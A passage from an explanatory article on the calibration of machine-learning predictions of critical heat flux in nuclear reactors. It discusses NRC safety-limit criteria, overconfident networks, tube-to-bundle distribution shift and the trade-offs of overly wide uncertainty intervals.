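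The first 95% is a one-sided coverage requirement, and the second allows for the limited number of experiments. Suppose an engineer proposes a limit and tests it in n independent experiments. A limit that is unsafe in 5% of cases would pass every test with probability 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 59, so 59 tests without a failure are enough. With 1,000 tests, the engineer can allow up to 38 failures, so measured coverage must be at least 96.2% to demonstrate 95%.

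The criterion leads to a minimum value for the ratio. According to the NRC's review, Exxon proposed a limit of 1.17 for a correlation based on 714 measurements, while the limit for the W-3 correlation it was using was 1.30. A limit of 1.17 allows the fuel to run at up to 85% of the predicted critical heat flux, while 1.30 allows 77%. For the same prediction, the lower limit permits 11% more heat, so a company has a strong commercial reason to prefer a model with smaller stated uncertainty.

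### How an overconfident network would shrink the margin

Older safety analyses made pessimistic assumptions at every step. The nuclear industry's alternative, called best estimate plus uncertainty, starts from the most realistic calculation and adds a margin for everything that could make it wrong. According to the NRC's guide to such calculations, the regulations on emergency cooling after a loss of coolant require the uncertainty to be quantified so that there is a "high probability" of staying within the limits.

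Under the review plan, applicants are asked to identify the source of each uncertainty, including instruments, manufacturing and the calculation itself, and to explain how they combine the uncertainties. The staff can be exacting about even small ones. In the NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, on a method from the reactor company NuScale, they initially called for a 1% uncertainty to cover the choice of vertical mesh size in the computer model. They dropped the requirement after NuScale showed that results from its chosen mesh were always conservative by about 1%.

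An overconfident network could undo much of this care. In an invented example, the correlation has an error of 8%, the measurements of plant conditions add 4% and the mesh adds 1%. If these are independent standard deviations, they combine to

√(8² + 4² + 1²) = 9%

With Gaussian errors and plenty of test data, the minimum ratio is 1/(1 − 1.645 × 0.09) = 1.17. If a network that also has an error of 8% but a stated uncertainty of only 2% replaces the correlation, the calculated total drops from 9% to 4.6% and the minimum ratio to 1.08. A plant running at that limit has a 20% chance of reaching the transition at its hottest point, instead of 5%, even though the fuel and the accuracy of the prediction are unchanged.

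### Bayesian networks and ensembles on heat-flux data

*Physics-Based Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (Furlong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared ensembles of 20 networks with Bayesian networks fitted by variational inference. The data came from experiments in which the water film inside a heated tube dried out. In the hybrid models, an established correlation gives a first estimate, which the network corrects. The table shows results for hybrids based on the Biasi correlation. The last column gives the area between the calibration curve and the ideal diagonal, so zero is best.

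| Model | Training points | Average error | Average stated standard deviation | Miscalibration area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 7,350 | 1.8% | 1.3% | 0.077 |
| Bayesian network | 7,350 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 0.023 |
| Ensemble | 9 | 6.1% | 1.9% | 0.188 |
| Bayesian network | 9 | 9.6% | 12.1% | 0.167 |

With plentiful data, the Bayesian network was less accurate than the ensemble but better calibrated. With nine training points, both were poorly calibrated, but the ensemble was overconfident and the Bayesian network underconfident, which is safer. Part of the difference is probably because the Bayesian network predicted a noise level, while the ensemble's standard deviation measured only disagreement among its members.

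Furlong and colleagues preferred the ensemble hybrid for a working safety code, mainly because it was more accurate. That preference seems risky if the code is ever used under conditions that are scarce in the data. However, the experiment tested performance on scarce conditions rather than under a deliberate shift, since the test cases were a random tenth of the same records.

Cazzola, Ghione and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Complex Physical Regimes via Coverage-oriented Uncertainty Quantification*, used a larger set of tube experiments that included both kinds of transition. Their Bayesian network's 95% intervals covered 95.6% of test cases. This is good calibration on familiar data, though it helped that they only considered settings that reached 95% coverage on validation data. The intervals were widest in the region between the two kinds of transition, where the physics is least settled.

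Noise made up nearly all of the interval's width. The average noise was 8.6% and the average model uncertainty, which comes from the sampled weights, was 2.2%, for a combined 8.9%. Without the model uncertainty, coverage would still be about 94% if errors are Gaussian, so the 95.6% coverage gives almost no information about the quality of the model uncertainty. In an unfamiliar reactor, the model uncertainty would have to increase sevenfold to double the interval's width if the predicted noise stayed the same.

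### From single tubes to fuel bundles

Most public measurements come from single heated tubes, but reactor fuel consists of bundles of rods held apart by grids, with water mixing between the channels. Applying a network trained on tube data to bundles therefore involves a distribution shift.

Furlong, Salko and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction of Critical Heat Flux in Rod Bundles*, tested three such networks on eight experiments with a 25-rod bundle. Three conventional methods underestimated the critical heat flux by 21% to 25% on average. A hybrid that corrected a standard look-up table had an average error of only 1.3%, but positive and negative errors cancelled out. The average size of its errors was 6.4%, less than half that of the next-best method.

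The hybrid was more accurate than the conventional methods, but it overestimated the limit in six of the eight experiments, by up to 13.5%, whereas the conventional methods always erred on the safe side by underestimating it. With a 13.5% overestimate, a rod at a calculated ratio of 1.17 has a true ratio of 1.03, which is barely safe. At a calculated ratio of 1.08, the true ratio is 0.95, and the rod has passed the transition. Furlong and colleagues describe the bias as undesirable where conservatism matters.

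A larger study, *Assessment of Machine Learning–Based Critical Heat Flux Models* (Furlong, de Melo Monteiro and colleagues, September 2026), tested tube-trained networks on square bundles from a database of 11,077 measurements. The networks' accuracy generally transferred well, and they beat the conventional methods across most bundle designs and conditions. A look-up-table hybrid that used only conditions at the point of interest performed best overall. On tubes, however, versions of that hybrid had an average error of 12.7%, compared with 8.3% for versions that also used the length of the heated tube, so choosing by accuracy on tubes would have meant picking the wrong model for bundles.

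Furlong and colleagues trained each kind of network 20 times but installed only one in the reactor code, so the code gets a single number and cannot use disagreement among the networks as a warning. Both bundle studies concern the accuracy of single predictions, so they leave untested whether a Bayesian network's intervals would widen enough from tubes to bundles.

### The rule against untested conditions

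US nuclear guidance discourages relying on a fitted model's uncertainty outside the range where the model was tested. The NRC's draft guide treats models of the transition as data-driven, even when physics has shaped their formulas, and says engineers should not use them outside the range of their validation data. The same reasoning applies at least as strongly to neural networks. The review plan also tells staff to check that correlations stay within their validation range when a plant raises its power, and that a new design is not an "unexplained or unwarranted extrapolation" of earlier ones.

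The range includes more than temperature and pressure. Many models take their inputs from another program that calculates the local flow, and the draft guide calls for full revalidation if an engineer moves such a model to a different program. Companies have also submitted separate correlations for different fuel designs. These practices offer some protection against conditional shift. Checking each variable's range separately can miss a new combination of values, like the hot, humid day in the two-weight example.

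Standards written for machine learning are less advanced. Wu and colleagues describe an effort by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) to develop procedures for judging the credibility of machine-learning models. They also describe an OECD Nuclear Energy Agency benchmark on critical heat flux, whose second phase is to include uncertainty. *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*, a conference abstract, reports that the ASME subcommittee has turned to building a general framework. One difficulty is that a single framework has to be useful across very different fields.

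### The cost of intervals that are too wide

Excessive caution also has drawbacks. Critical heat flux limits the output of many operating reactors and how fully they can use their fuel, so a correlation that predicts it 25% too low may leave safe capacity unused.

In the heatwave example, suppose each megawatt of reserve costs $1 an hour and each megawatt of unmet demand costs $40. The correct interval costs about $23 an hour on average, including shortfalls. The interval with 54% coverage, which is 2.65 times too narrow, costs $61, and one that is 2.65 times too wide costs $52. If unmet demand costs $400 a megawatt, as it might where a shortfall damages equipment, the narrow interval costs about $540 an hour and the wide one still costs $52. The case for erring on the wide side is therefore much stronger when a miss is catastrophic than when it is only expensive.

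Wide intervals can also make a system less safe by producing false alarms. Suppose one hour in 1,000 is dangerous, and an alarm catches 95% of dangerous hours but also sounds in 5% of safe ones. Only about one alarm in 54 is real. If a wider interval raises the two rates to 99% and 20%, the alarm catches slightly more of the dangerous hours, but only about one alarm in 200 is real. Operators who have dismissed hundreds of false alarms may well dismiss a real one.

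Engineers also cannot assume that a physics-based model has reliable uncertainty. Wu and colleagues note that analysts have usually relied on expert opinion or their own judgement to specify the uncertainty of such a model's inputs. The equations can also leave out important physics. In one of their examples, a fuel program cannot fully reproduce the burst of gas that fuel releases when power changes quickly. In the eight bundle experiments, the user of the reactor code had to choose a coefficient for how strongly water mixes between channels, and this choice could change the predicted critical heat flux by more than 50%. Furlong and colleagues used a value that an earlier study had optimised for that particular bundle, but an engineer with a new fuel design would not have such a value.
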